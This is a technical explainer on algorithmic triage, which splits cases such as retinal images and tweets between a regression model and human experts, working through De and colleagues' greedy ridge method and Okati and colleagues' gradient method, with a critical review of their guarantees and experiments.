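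Under these conditions, every hand-over lowers the loss, whichever cases have already gone. De and colleagues prove this with matrix algebra, but there is also a short argument. Consider the least that case i could add to the model's side of the loss. Even a model fitted to that case alone would have to pay

yᵢ² · λ / (λ + ‖xᵢ‖²)

in squared error and penalty together. The second condition makes the fraction λ/(λ + ‖xᵢ‖²) larger than γ, so the model must pay more than γyᵢ² for the case. By the first condition, the person costs less than γyᵢ². Handing over the case is therefore cheaper even if the model's coefficients stay as they are, and refitting the model can only reduce the loss further.

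In the four-case example, the model's lowest possible loss is 1.96 for the value 10, 2.37 for 11, 2.82 for 12 and 18.84 for 31. The human error of 1 is below all of these, and both conditions hold with γ = 0.015.

The person does not have to be more accurate than the model for this to work. In the table's next-to-last row, the model keeps only the 10 and predicts 9.80, a squared error of 0.04. The person's squared error would be 1, about 26 times as large. Handing over the 10 still lowers the loss from 4.96 to 4.00, because it removes a penalty of 1.92. De and colleagues note that their result does not require the person to be better, and they prove that a model fitted to a single case can be more accurate than the person on that case while both conditions hold.

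So a clinic cannot use the training loss to decide how many cases to hand over. Without a budget, the best solution under these conditions is to hand over every case. The squared errors in the last column of the table are lowest after two hand-overs and then rise, but the greedy algorithm would still continue until it reaches n.

The conditions are also harder to satisfy than they appear. Some of the retinal images in De and colleagues' experiments have a true severity of 0, and no human error can be less than γ times zero. The first condition also depends on where the scale starts. If the clinic subtracted 10 from each of the four values, the person would be just as accurate, but the condition would fail for the two smallest values.

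The second condition requires the ridge fit to be smaller than the ordinary least-squares fit by at least a fraction γ in every direction of the feature space. With one feature and γ = 0.04, this is only a 4% reduction. But with 50 uncorrelated features that vary equally, the fit must shrink to less than a third of its least-squares size. A clinic that chose λ for accurate predictions might well choose a value too small for the theory to apply.

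### Diminishing returns

Proofs about greedy algorithms usually rely on diminishing returns. Chen and Kuhnle (2026), in *Curvature Beyond Positivity*, mention placing sensors as one application: a new sensor adds at least as much to a small network as it would to a larger one that contains it. Let F(S) be the value of a set S. The function F is *submodular* if

F(S ∪ {k}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {k}) − F(T)

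whenever T contains S and k is outside T. If F also starts at zero and never falls as the set grows, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value under a cap on the number chosen, or about 63%.

De and colleagues maximise −log ℓ(S). Because of the logarithm, gains measure proportional cuts in the loss, but the best split and the greedy algorithm's choices stay the same.

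These gains do not always diminish. In the four-case example, handing over the 12 before any other case cuts the loss by 7%, from 322.08 to 299.34. If the 10 and the 11 have already been handed over, handing over the 12 leaves the model with only the 31, which it can fit almost exactly. The loss then falls by 89%, from 200.63 to 21.84.

A weaker property allows for this. A function is *α-submodular* if

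F(S ∪ {k}) − F(S) ≥ (1 − α) [F(T ∪ {k}) − F(T)]

for the same S, T and k. With α = 0 this is ordinary submodularity. With α = 0.75, a case's gain now must be at least a quarter of what its gain could become later. In the example, handing over the 12 gains 0.073 on the log scale at the start and 2.218 after the 10 and the 11 have gone. The first gain is only 3.3% of the second, and no other comparison gives a lower ratio, so α is 0.967.

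### Writing the log loss as a difference

To show that α is below 1 in general, De and colleagues first rewrite the log loss. Let A be the total human error on handed-over cases plus the sum of squares yᵀy over kept cases. Let b = Xᵀy and D = XᵀX + λkI, again using kept cases only. The formula for the loss is then ℓ(S) = A − bᵀD⁻¹b. Now arrange the three quantities in one larger matrix M, with A in the top left corner, D in the bottom right, and b along the other two edges. A standard identity for determinants gives

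det M = det D · (A − bᵀD⁻¹b)

The bracket is the loss, so taking logarithms gives

log ℓ(S) = log det M − log det D

Under full automation in the four-case example, A is 1,326, b is 64 and D is 4.08. The determinant of M is 1,326 × 4.08 − 64² = 1,314.08, and dividing it by D gives 322.08 again.

Both terms on the right are submodular under De and colleagues' conditions. Handing over a case subtracts a fixed block from M and another from D. The two conditions ensure that the block subtracted from M is positive semidefinite, so subtracting it never makes M larger in any direction. As more cases are handed over, each block removes a larger proportion of what is left. In the example, D falls from 4.08 to 3.06 and then to 2.04, so its logarithm drops by 0.29 and then by 0.41. The change becomes more negative as the set grows, which is what submodularity means for a decreasing function. De and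 colleagues call the two functions nondecreasing in the paper's abstract but nonincreasing in the theorem itself.

This rewriting alone does not give a guarantee. Gatmiry and Gomez Rodriguez (2018), in *Non-submodular Function Maximization subject to a Matroid Constraint, with Applications*, note that any set function is a difference of two submodular functions, and that in general no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the best value of such a difference. De and colleagues use the rewriting to compare an existing heuristic with the greedy algorithm, though that heuristic guarantees only that the loss never gets worse from one step to the next. The rewriting also helps them derive an upper limit on α from quantities an analyst can calculate.

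### What the guarantee promises

De and colleagues state that the greedy algorithm's value of −log ℓ(S) is at least θ times the best possible value, where

θ = 1 / (1 + 1/(1 − α))

The factor θ is 1/2 when α is 0, and it approaches 0 as α approaches 1.

The guarantee cannot be right as literally stated. The theorem that bounds α assumes that the total human error is at least 1, which an analyst can arrange by rescaling the data. Under the other conditions, the loss is then above 1 for every split that leaves the model any cases, so −log ℓ(S) is negative. Multiplying a negative number by θ brings it closer to zero, so the guarantee would require the greedy algorithm to do better than the best possible split. In the four-case example with a budget of one, the lowest possible loss is 10.12, but the literal guarantee would put the greedy algorithm's loss at 3.18 or less.

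The error comes from how the paper applies a theorem by Gatmiry and Gomez Rodriguez. Their proof pairs each case chosen by the greedy algorithm with a case from the best set. When the algorithm made its choice, the paired case offered no larger gain than the chosen one, and by α-submodularity its gain can later grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α). Adding up the pairs shows that the best set's value is at most F(S) plus 1/(1 − α) times the sum of the greedy algorithm's gains. The proof then replaces this sum with F(S), but the gains add up to F(S) − F(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, so this step works only if F(∅) is zero.

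Gatmiry and Gomez Rodriguez do not list this requirement in their theorem. Bian, Buhmann and colleagues state it for a similar result in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017), and they also require that F is never negative. Chen and Kuhnle wrote in 2026 that every earlier guarantee of this multiplicative kind needed a non-negative function.

The repair is simple. Replace −log ℓ(S) with log ℓ(∅) − log ℓ(S), where ℓ(∅) is the loss under full automation. The new function starts at zero and never falls, and every gain is the same as before, so α does not change either. The theorem then gives

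log ℓ(∅) − log ℓ(S_greedy) ≥ θ · [log ℓ(∅) − log ℓ(S_best)]

The guarantee is therefore that the greedy algorithm achieves at least a share θ of the largest possible reduction in log loss relative to full automation.

This guarantee is weak. Even with α = 0, it allows a loss as high as the geometric mean of the full-automation loss and the best loss. For two hand-overs in the four-case example, that mean is 46.9, while the best loss is 6.82. With the example's actual α of 0.967, θ is about 0.03 and the bound on the loss rises to 285. The greedy algorithm reaches the best loss of 6.82.

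Checking every possible split to find α is impractical for real datasets, so an analyst would have to use the upper limit that De and colleagues calculate. In this example, it guarantees only that the loss is at most 321.9, barely below the 322.08 under full automation. The limit depends on the ratio of the smallest saving from any single case to the total loss under full automation. With more training cases, the total loss grows but the smallest saving does not, so the limit tends to become less useful. De and colleagues call for tighter bounds on α to explain how well the algorithm performs in practice.

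A better guarantee was already available for budgets, which only cap the number of cases, whereas Gatmiry and Gomez Rodriguez wrote their theorem for general constraints on which sets are allowed. *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (Feldman and Ward, 2026) reviews the results for plain caps. These use the *submodularity ratio*, which compares the sum of the gains from adding several cases separately with the gain from adding them all together. If the ratio is ρ, the greedy algorithm achieves at least a share 1 − e^(−ρ) of the best value, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more for all such functions. Since ρ is at least 1 − α, this share is always larger than θ. In the four-case example, ρ is 0.129, and the guaranteed upper bound on the loss falls from 285 to 202.

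These guarantees require a positive λ, so none of them applies to the instance in the hardness proof, which sets λ to 0. The guarantees also cover only the penalised loss on the training cases, where the true values and human errors are known. The greedy algorithm returns a set of coefficients and a list of training cases for people. A new photograph is not on that list, so the clinic still needs a rule for deciding whether to hand it over to a person, and the guarantees do not cover that rule's mistakes.

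## How the ridge method chose cases and performed on new data

The greedy algorithm uses the true value and the human error of every case, and the clinic knows neither for a new photograph. De and colleagues therefore train a separate classifier to predict, using only x, whether the algorithm would give a case to the person or the regression. The errors they report on new data depend on the regression, the person and this classifier together.

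### The imitating rule

Each training case gets the label +1 if the greedy algorithm handed it over and −1 if the algorithm left it with the model. The rule learns to predict this label from the features. It never uses the true values or the human errors. De and colleagues tried three kinds of classifier:

- *Nearest neighbour* finds the training case most similar to the new one and treats the new one the same way.
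- *Logistic regression* turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability and hands over the case if the probability is above a cut-off.
- *A small neural network*, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, also applies a cut-off to its output.

A clinic with limited staff needs the rule to hand over about the right number of new cases. De and colleagues prove that the nearest-neighbour rule hands over the same expected share of cases as in training, provided that the distribution of inputs does not change. Each training case is the nearest neighbour for one region of possible inputs, and they argue that each region should contain an equal share of new cases on average.

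The proof treats the handed-over cases as if the algorithm had picked them without regard to x, but the algorithm may favour cases at the edges, which are nearest to a larger share of new points. If four training points fall at random on an interval, the outer two are nearest to 60% of new points on average, not 50%. The effect is tiny with 400 training points and one feature, where handing over the outermost 40 gives a share of 10.2% instead of 10%, but it may not be small with 50 features. The proof does not cover logistic regression or the neural network, but for those an analyst can adjust the cut-off using unlabelled cases, as Denis and colleagues do.

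The rule can hand over the right number of cases and still choose the wrong ones, because it learns only which training cases were handed over, not how large the model's errors were. Suppose a model scores nine in ten sharp photographs exactly right and misses the tenth by three points. It misses every blurred photograph by one point, as often too high as too low. The average squared error is 0.9 for sharp photographs and 1 for blurred ones, so if the person is equally good at both, the clinic should hand over new blurred photographs first. But the largest errors in the training data are on a few sharp photographs, and with a small budget the algorithm hands over only those. The rule imitates those choices and learns to hand over sharp photographs first. A rule that predicts the size of the errors, as Raghu and colleagues' does, would avoid this mistake if its predictions were accurate enough.

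*Classification Under Human Assistance* (2020), a companion paper on yes-or-no decisions, uses an even simpler rule on its medical data: a logistic regression whose only input is the absolute value of the classifier's score. This rule can learn to give a person the cases the classifier is unsure about, but it can't distinguish between two equally uncertain cases when the person is good at only one of them.

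### Tests on generated data

De and colleagues first generated 400 training cases and 100 test cases. They drew each feature uniformly from an interval and computed y from the average of the features in one of two ways. In the *logistic* data, y follows an S-shaped curve. In the *Gaussian* data, they describe y as normally distributed around the average itself. They drew the human errors at random, without regard to x, so x could not be used to predict which cases the person would handle well or badly.

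Data with one feature can be plotted to show which cases the model kept. As the budget grew from 80 to 320 cases, the model kept the cases in the logistic data where the curve was closest to a straight line. In the Gaussian data, people took the cases in the tails.

The Gaussian result is puzzling. If y were normally distributed around x, the true relationship would be a straight line, and a linear model would have no region of poor fit to leave to people. With x between −1 and 1, the responses would also run from about −1 to 1, but De and colleagues plot responses between roughly 0.18 and 0.20. A bell-shaped curve fits these values better, since a normal density with a standard deviation of 2 is 0.199 at x = 0 and 0.176 at x = ±1. If they generated the data from such a curve, a straight line has the wrong shape for both datasets, and the tests cover only the situation in which a model gains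 most from leaving out some cases.

With five features, the greedy algorithm had a lower test error than every alternative at every budget. At some budgets, the model and the person together also did better than either did alone. De and colleagues then repeated the test with five levels of human error. The team's error fell steadily as people took more cases when human error was low, but handing over cases brought no benefit when human error was high.

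On the logistic data, nearest neighbour and the neural network were better imitating rules than logistic regression at most budgets. A likely reason is that logistic regression divides the inputs with one flat boundary, so it cannot hand over both ends of a range to people and keep the middle for the model.

### Tweets and retinal images

De and colleagues then used four public datasets.

| Dataset | Cases | True value y | Person's score |
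|---|---|---|---|
| Hatespeech | About 25,000 tweets | Average score from three to five annotators | One annotator's score, picked at random |
| Stare-H | About 400 retinal images | One expert's score for bleeding | Simulated |
| Stare-D | The same images | One expert's score for drusen, a disease with yellow spots on the retina | Simulated |
| Messidor | 400 eye images | One expert's score for edema, or swelling | Simulated |

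Existing neural networks turned each image into 1,000 or 4,096 numbers, and a text tool turned each tweet into 100. De and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most across the cases, to reduce these to 50 features, so the ridge regression had only 50 coefficients to learn. They trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the other 20%, which is about 80 images in each eye dataset. The small datasets also limit what the regression can learn when people take over many cases. If people take 80% of 320 training images, the regression must fit its 50 coefficients to the remaining 64.

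They compared the greedy algorithm with four alternatives:

- *Triage* applies Raghu and colleagues' ranking to a ridge regression fitted to all the training cases.
- *Robust regression*, adapted from Bhatia and colleagues, hands over the cases that look corrupt.
- *Distorted greedy* also adds one case at a time, but it gives less weight to the savings from early choices.
- *The difference heuristic* uses the rewriting of the log loss as a difference of two submodular functions.

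Each method got its own imitating rule.

The greedy algorithm had the lowest test error for most budgets, and De and colleagues found its advantage statistically significant (p = 0.001) for most of them. They also varied the number of training tweets from 100 to 5,000 and the number of Messidor features from 25 to 125, and the greedy algorithm still had the lowest error in most of these tests.

The exceptions may matter to a clinic that can hand over only a few cases, such as 40 of 400 images. In the 2020 conference version, which used about 1,000 tweets and only the nearest-neighbour rule, De and colleagues report that triage and distorted greedy sometimes did slightly better when people took few cases.

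On both training and test data, people received the cases on which the model's error would have been highest. This can make sense. For example, two photographs both have a drusen score of 0, but one contains yellow spots caused by diabetic retinopathy, which a model could easily mistake for drusen. The algorithm gave that photograph to a person and left the other to the model. But part of the pattern is automatic, because a model usually fits a case worse once that case is removed from its training data, as with the 31 in the four-case example.

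### The plateau and the U-shaped curve

On the real data, the combined error of the model and the people stopped falling once people took about 30% of the cases. De and colleagues conclude that halving the clinical workload would be about as accurate as sending every image to an expert. Once the error levels off, handing over another case replaces the model's error with a human error of about the same size. Where the error levels off therefore depends on how accurate the person is, and De and colleagues chose that accuracy themselves for the eye images.

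In a separate test, the human error was set very low on a fraction of the images and high on the rest. For the bleeding scores, for example, it was 0.0001 on the easy images and 0.25 on the others. As the budget for handing over images grew, the team's error fell while there were still images the person could score well, then rose once the share handed over exceeded that fraction.

Suppose the person is accurate on 40 of 100 images, the human errors are the two given above, and the model's squared error is 0.12 on every image. If the person takes the easy images first, the averages are as follows.

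| Images handed over | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 |
| 20 | 0.096 |
| **40** | **0.072** |
| 70 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.150 |

The person is worse than the model on average, but the team's lowest error is only slightly more than half the model's. After 40 images, each additional hand-over increases the team's error. The greedy algorithm would still use its whole budget, so a clinic would have to find the best budget by trying several on cases it had set aside. The method in *Classification Under Human Assistance* can stop early because it hands over a case only if the weighted saving exceeds the human error. In tests, it used less than its budget when human error was high.

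De and colleagues take the U-shaped curve as a sign that their algorithm learns how human and machine errors depend on the case. But they do not explain how they chose the images on which the person was accurate. If they chose them at random, the imitating rule could not predict from a new photograph whether the person would score it well. The curve could still be U-shaped, because the rule would first hand over images the model was bad at and later hand over images the model was good at.

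### Simulated experts

Each retinal image came with only one expert's score. De and colleagues used that score as the true value, so they had to simulate the person's prediction. Okati and colleagues later wrote that they had found very few large public datasets with several human predictions for each case.

For each image, the simulation draws a probability for every possible score from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which generates random lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws the expert's score using those probabilities. For an image with a true bleeding score of 0, the distribution's weights for the scores from 0 to 4 are 6, 3, 2, 2 and 1. On average, the simulated expert therefore gives such an image the correct score only 6 times in 14, and the most severe score once in 14. A real specialist would be unlikely to mistake no bleeding for the most severe bleeding so often.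 On the five-point scale, these weights imply an average squared error of about 3.2, but the plotted team errors are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Either the plots use a different scale or the experiments used different weights.

In this example the weights depend only on the true severity score, so human error on two photographs with the same score differs only by chance. A real specialist might struggle with poor lighting or an unusual retina, and a rule could learn to recognise such images, but the simulated expert has no such weaknesses.

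In the conference version, De and colleagues used a simpler simulation in which the expert was correct with probability 0.9 and otherwise wrong by one point. The human error is therefore 0.1 on every image, so it cannot affect which cases the algorithm chooses for a given budget. Apart from the separate test with easy and hard images, the 2020 results on eye images don't show whether the method can use differences in a person's ability.

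The tweets have real human labels, but these were not originally severity scores. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, asked workers to sort tweets into three categories (hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither). Averaging the labels means giving each category a number and assuming that the steps between them are equal. The medical scores raise the same problem, because squared loss counts every one-grade miss the same, although a miss may matter far more if it decides whether a patient sees a specialist.

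The tweet data also make people look too accurate, because each annotator's score counts towards the average used as the true value. The human error is exactly zero when all the annotators agree, which they did on about 66% of the tweets, according to Davidson and colleagues' figures. When three annotators' scores vary independently, the expected squared gap between one annotator's score and their average is half what it would be for a new annotator's score.

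In all these experiments, the greedy algorithm also had the human error for every training case, which a clinic would have to measure or estimate. No person took over a case in a live test; De and colleagues list such a trial as future work. People may also behave differently when they receive a stream of difficult cases. *Classification Under Human Assistance* points out that one person's judgements may be correlated when they review items one after another.

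### Separating the regression from the rule

The reported test errors are totals for the whole team, and the imitating rule accounts for a noticeable part of them. On the real data, logistic regression was the best rule and nearest neighbour the worst, the reverse of their order on the logistic data. A simple boundary may have been easier to learn reliably from only about 320 training images with 50 features. In De and colleagues' plots for Messidor, the error axis runs to about 0.34 with logistic regression and 0.7 with nearest neighbour, although only the rule differs.

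The test cases have known true values and human errors, so an experimenter could measure the rule's contribution directly by comparing its split with the best split for a given regression. Each misdirected case adds the difference between the model's error and the person's to the total error.

Such a comparison would still not show how much the regression gained from training only on the cases left to it. Of the four alternatives, only triage trains on all the cases, but it also gives people different cases than the greedy algorithm does. De and colleagues could have isolated the effect of training by keeping triage's split and refitting its regression to the cases left to the model, or by keeping the greedy algorithm's split and using a regression fitted to all the cases. They report neither test, so their results support only the method as a whole.

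Training for the split also makes the rule's mistakes more harmful. In the four-case example, retraining cuts the total error from 78 to 3 if the person takes the 31, but raises it from 302 to 402 if the rule misses the 31 and the model keeps every case. Retraining therefore lowers the average error only if the rule misses the 31 less than about 43% of the time.

Okati and colleagues found the same danger in a small synthetic test. A model trained for its share of the cases had an average loss of 0.0009 with the hand-over rule that suited it. Its loss rose to 0.0031 with a rule designed for the fully automated model, while the fully automated model had a loss of only 0.0020 with that rule.

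## 2021: when training for full automation gives the wrong model

The greedy method for ridge regression relies on a formula for the best coefficients, and neural networks have no such formula. In *Learning under algorithmic triage*, Gomez Rodriguez notes that the ridge method is hard to extend to deep learning for reasons like this. Okati and colleagues therefore built a method on gradients, which engineers already use to train neural networks. They also found a condition under which the best model for full automation is no longer the best once people take some cases.

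### The best rule for a given model

Suppose the model is fixed and only the hand-over rule is still open. Let D(x) be the model's expected loss minus the person's, for cases with features x:

D(x) = E[ (m(x) − y)² | x ] − E[ c(x, y) | x ]

The team's loss can then be written as

L(π, m) = E[ (m(x) − y)² ] − E[ π(x) · D(x) ]

The left-hand term is the loss under full automation, which the rule cannot change. The other term is the saving from handing cases over. To make the saving as large as possible, the rule should hand over the cases with the largest D(x), and stop when the budget runs out or D(x) falls to zero. The best rule is therefore a threshold:

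- hand over the case if D(x) > t, and
- keep it otherwise.

With no budget limit, t is zero. If the budget is too small to cover every case with a positive D(x), t rises until only a share b of the cases has D(x) above t. Okati and colleagues derive t as the multiplier on the budget constraint, so t is also roughly how much a clinic's total loss would fall if it had time to read one more image.

In the four-case example, the model that outputs 16 has differences of 35, 24, 15 and 224 for the values 10, 11, 12 and 31. If the person can take one case, any threshold between 35 and 224 selects only the 31. Without a cap, the threshold is zero and the person gets all four.

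Earlier rules are versions of this one. Raghu and colleagues rank cases by an estimate of D(x). If the human error is a constant r and the model predicts the conditional mean, D(x) equals σ²(x) − r, which gives the rule of Denis and colleagues. The budget version again requires that no cases tie at the cut-off.

Any model therefore gains from handing over cases if the person is more accurate than the model on some recognisable group of them. This includes models trained in the ordinary way, so the gain doesn't show whether training should change.

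### The gradient condition

The *gradient* of the loss is how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. At the best parameters, the gradients of individual cases are usually not zero, but they sum to zero because the cases that would raise a parameter balance those that would lower it.

A model that outputs a constant m has one parameter, and the gradient for a case with value y is 2(m − y). In the four-case example:

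| True value | Gradient at output 16 | Gradient at output 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 11 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | −2 |
| 31 | −30 | −40 |
| **Sum over all four** | **0** | **−40** |
| **Sum without the 31** | **30** | **0** |

At an output of 16, the gradient from the 31 exactly offsets the gradients from the three smaller values. Once a person takes over the 31, the remaining gradients sum to 30, so lowering the output reduces the loss on the remaining cases until the output reaches 11.

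The main proposition of Okati and colleagues extends this to any model with gradients. When a model is trained for full automation, its loss gradients sum to zero over all cases, so the sum over the kept cases is minus the sum over the handed-over ones. If the sum over the handed-over cases is not zero, neither is the sum over the kept cases, and a small step in the right direction lowers the model's loss on the cases it keeps. The person's loss stays the same because the split has not changed. Choosing a new split to suit the adjusted model can lower the total loss further but cannot raise it. Some other model must therefore have a lower total loss than the one trained for full automation.

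The direction of the errors matters here as well as their size. Suppose the values are 1, 10, 12 and 21, the model predicts the same constant for all of them, and a person has time to take two, with a squared error of 1 on each. Training for full automation gives the constant 11, and the person takes the 1 and the 21. The gradients of the model's squared error on those two values are 20 and −20, which cancel. The best constant for the 10 and the 12 is therefore still 11, so retraining on them doesn't improve the model, even though it misses both handed-over values by ten.

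Okati and colleagues therefore overstate the result in their conference slides, where they claim that training for the split helps whenever the full-automation model cannot perfectly predict the handed-over cases. The example above and every model class that satisfies weak realizability are exceptions, because under squared loss the expected gradient is zero at any x where the model predicts the conditional mean.

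Even when the sum is zero, the full-automation model may not be the best one. In the original four-case example with no cap, the person takes over every case from the model that outputs 16, so the sum covers all the gradients and is zero. But the model that outputs 11.5 and keeps the 11 and the 12 gives a lower total error.

An analyst can use the condition as a test after ordinary training by finding the best split of cases between the model and people, then averaging the gradient over the cases the model keeps. Gomez Rodriguez states the result in this form. The test also works for a model trained in any other way. If the average gradient is not zero, a better model exists.

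### Training on the kept cases

The algorithm uses this test as its training step. It needs the true value and at least one human prediction for every training case.

1. Start with the rule that keeps every case, and train the model.
2. Take a small batch of training cases. For each one, subtract the person's loss from the model's current loss.
3. Keep the share 1 − b of the batch with the smallest differences. If the model has a lower loss than the person on more cases than that, keep all of those.
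4. Update the model's parameters using only the gradients of the kept cases.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 over many passes through the data.
6. Label each training case according to whether the final model would hand it over, and train a second model to predict this label from x.

Steps 2 to 5 add little to ordinary training beyond sorting each batch. Step 6 is the same kind of imitation that De and colleagues used.

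Unlike the greedy algorithm, this one can move a case from the person back to the model, because it ranks the cases again in every batch. It can still settle on a poor split. In one example, the values are 10, 11, 28, 32 and 35, the human error is 1 on each case, and the person has time for three cases. A model trained for full automation outputs 23.2. Its errors are largest on 10, 11 and 35, so the person takes those. Training on the other two cases moves the output to 30, where the ranking selects the same three cases for the person, and the algorithm stops with a total squared error of 11. The total would be 3.5 if the model kept 10 and 11 instead. The algorithm would reach that split if training began with an output near 10, so it may be worth trying several starting points.

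Okati and colleagues prove that each round lowers the team's loss if the training steps are small enough relative to the curvature of the loss. While the split is fixed, gradient steps lower the loss on the kept cases. Switching to the updated model's best split then cannot raise the team's loss. Improvement stops once the gradient on the kept cases reaches zero, so in general the result is a local minimum, as in the five-value example. The proof also assumes exact gradients and a split that stays fixed for a whole round, but the published pseudocode re-ranks the cases in every batch.

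For convex losses, they offer a stronger guarantee. As the rounds continue, the gap between the team's loss and the best possible loss falls to at most

4H²Λ_max / (Λ_min² (1 − b)²)

where H limits how fast the loss can change with the parameters, and Λ_min and Λ_max are the lowest and highest curvature of the loss. The budget matters because a model that keeps few cases has less data to pin down its parameters. Handing over half the cases multiplies the limit by four, and handing over 90% multiplies it by 100. With b = 1, which places no cap on hand-overs, the limit is infinite.

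Evidence that the algorithm finds good models has to come from experiments rather than this guarantee, because the same assumptions imply a tighter limit for any permitted parameters, trained or not. If the best possible split is held fixed, the loss on its kept cases has a curvature of at least Λ_min(1 − b) but cannot rise by more than H per unit of distance. So no permitted parameters can be further than 2H/(Λ_min(1 − b)) from the best ones, and their loss can exceed the best by at most H times that distance, or 2H²/(Λ_min(1 − b)). This is never more than half the limit in the theorem.

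The training step also departs from the theory, because the threshold rule compares expected losses at each x, while the algorithm ranks training cases by their actual losses, which depend on y. Suppose a group of photographs all look alike to the model, and nine in ten have a severity of 0 while the tenth has a severity of 4. The best prediction for the group is the average, 0.4. With a budget of 10% and people who are equally accurate on every photograph, the algorithm hands over the photographs with a severity of 4 and trains the model to output 0. But the clinic has no rule that can pick those photographs out of a new batch. On new photographs from this group, an output of 0 has an average squared error of 1.6, against 1.44 for 0.4.

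### One curve for two kinds of case

Okati and colleagues tested the theory on a small regression task where they knew that training for full automation would give the wrong model. They drew 72 values of x at random between −3 and 3, and computed y from an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). θ was 1 in two quarters of the range (a gentle curve) and 5 in the other two (a steep one). The model had a single θ for the whole range, so its class did not contain the conditional mean. The person's predictions were the true values plus random noise, with a different variance in each quarter. They did not limit how many cases the person could take over.

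| Model trained for | Hand-over rule | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | None | 0.0053 |
| Full automation | Best for this model | 0.0020 |
| The split | Best for this model | 0.0009 |
| The split | Best for the full-automation model | 0.0031 |

Adding a hand-over rule to the full-automation model cut the loss by 62%. Training the model for the split of cases between the model and people cut the remaining loss by 55%.

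A calculation with x spread evenly over the range shows where these gains come from. The best single curve for full automation has a θ of about 1.9, a compromise between the two true curves. The table compares this curve's average squared error with the error of a model that follows the gentle curve exactly.

| Range of x | True curve | Human error | Compromise curve | Gentle curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
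| −3 to −1.5 | Gentle | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0 |
| −1.5 to 0 | Steep | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 0 to 1.5 | Gentle | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 1.5 to 3 | Steep | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

A model that follows the gentle curve has no error on half the range. People can take the other half, where they are most accurate, and the team's average loss is 0.00075, close to the reported 0.0009. If the model followed the steep curve, people would have to take the quarters where they are least accurate, and the loss would be 0.003. The model should therefore learn the curve that leaves people the cases they handle best, which would be the steep curve if the human errors were reversed.

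The table also shows where the 0.0031 comes from. The compromise curve is very accurate for high values of x, so its rule gives the model nearly every case above about 1.6. The gentle curve never learned those cases. Its average error on them is about six times the person's, and they account for more than half of the team's loss. The same rule sends people most of the cases between 0 and 1.5, which the gentle curve would have predicted exactly.

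In this example, retraining the model once on the cases that suit the compromise curve lowers the team's loss by only about 1%, because those cases still come from both true curves. The large gain comes from repeating the split and the retraining. As θ falls, the model does better on the gentle quarters and worse on the steep ones, so the next split gives it more of the gentle quarters and fewer of the steep ones.

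The reported full-automation loss of 0.0053 seems low. If x is spread evenly, no single curve could bring it below about 0.010. The sample may have been unusual, or the paper may scale the model's loss differently. The calculation still puts the four settings in the same order as the paper does. All four reported losses are for the training cases, which were split between people and the model using known losses, so they leave out the mistakes that a rule for assigning new cases would make.

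### The version for support vector machines

Before the gradient method, De, Okati and two colleagues extended the ridge approach to yes-or-no decisions. *Classification Under Human Assistance*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, uses *support vector machines*, which separate two classes with a boundary and try to leave a margin on either side of it. The loss is zero for a case on the correct side and outside the margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to how far the case falls short. The paper measures the person's error in the same way, using a score for how strongly the person favours one class.

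As in regression, the objective adds the penalty λ‖w‖² once for every kept case, finding the best split is NP-hard by the same link to robust least squares, and new cases need a separate rule. In ridge regression, though, every case off the line affects the coefficients, while in a support vector machine a case well clear of the margin has an effect only through the penalty, so handing it over leaves the boundary almost unchanged. In tests on generated data, the algorithm mostly handed over cases on the wrong side of the boundary, and as the budget grew, fewer of the kept cases fell inside the margin.

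The paper also treats the human error differently. Let g(S) be the reduction in the model's part of the loss when people take the set S, and let c(S) be their total error on it. The aim is to maximise g(S) − c(S). The paper uses the *distorted greedy* algorithm, one of the alternatives in the ridge experiments, in which the weight on each saving rises to 1 by the last step. It guarantees

g(S) − c(S) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) · g(S_best) − c(S_best)

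where γ is the submodularity ratio of g. Because g starts at zero and never falls, this avoids the problem with negative values in the ridge guarantee. It is still weak. Handing over nothing already achieves a value of zero, so the guarantee is useful only if the right-hand side is positive. For machines without a constant term, the paper's lower bound on γ is always below 1/8, and at that value people's total error would have to be less than 12% of the saving. For machines with a constant term, the bound shrinks in proportion to the number of training cases.

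The experiments used three sets of retinal images, with 373 to 705 images each, and simulated experts with error rates of 14% to 20%. The limit on the share of cases people could take was never above 20%, because the theory requires enough cases of both classes to stay with the model. For most of the limits tested, the method made fewer errors than two versions of Raghu and colleagues' approach, which both trained the model on all the cases. It helped both when people alone were more accurate than the model and when the model alone was more accurate. As in the ridge experiments, the comparison does not separate the effect of the training from the effect of choosing which cases people take.

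### Tweets, galaxies and a later comparison

Okati and colleagues tested their method on neural networks that sort cases into classes. One task used 24,783 tweets from the hate-speech data, and the other used 10,000 images of galaxies, each of which at least 30 people had labelled as spiral or "early type". The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, but the threshold rule and the gradient condition apply as they do in regression. During training, the networks became steadily more accurate on the cases they kept, while their loss on the others rose sharply. One of the four competing methods, which had no counterpart in the ridge experiments, trained a network on all the cases and then fitted a hand-over rule to it. The method trained for the split achieved the lowest error on each dataset across all the budgets tried, with a budget of 80% for the tweets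 and 60% for the galaxies. As with the tweets in the ridge experiments, the same people supplied both the true classes and the human predictions, which makes the human predictions look too accurate.

*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) later compared the method with Raghu and colleagues' approach, which trains on all the cases, on 12 classification tasks. The simpler approach was more accurate on ten and tied on one. On the hate-speech data, it reached 92.1% accuracy, against 90.6% for the method trained for the split. Mozannar and colleagues attribute the method's poor result to their data, which had a single human prediction for each case, whereas the original tests used probabilities estimated from several people. With only one prediction per case, as many clinics would have, the algorithm cannot distinguish a lucky guess from skill when it ranks the training cases.

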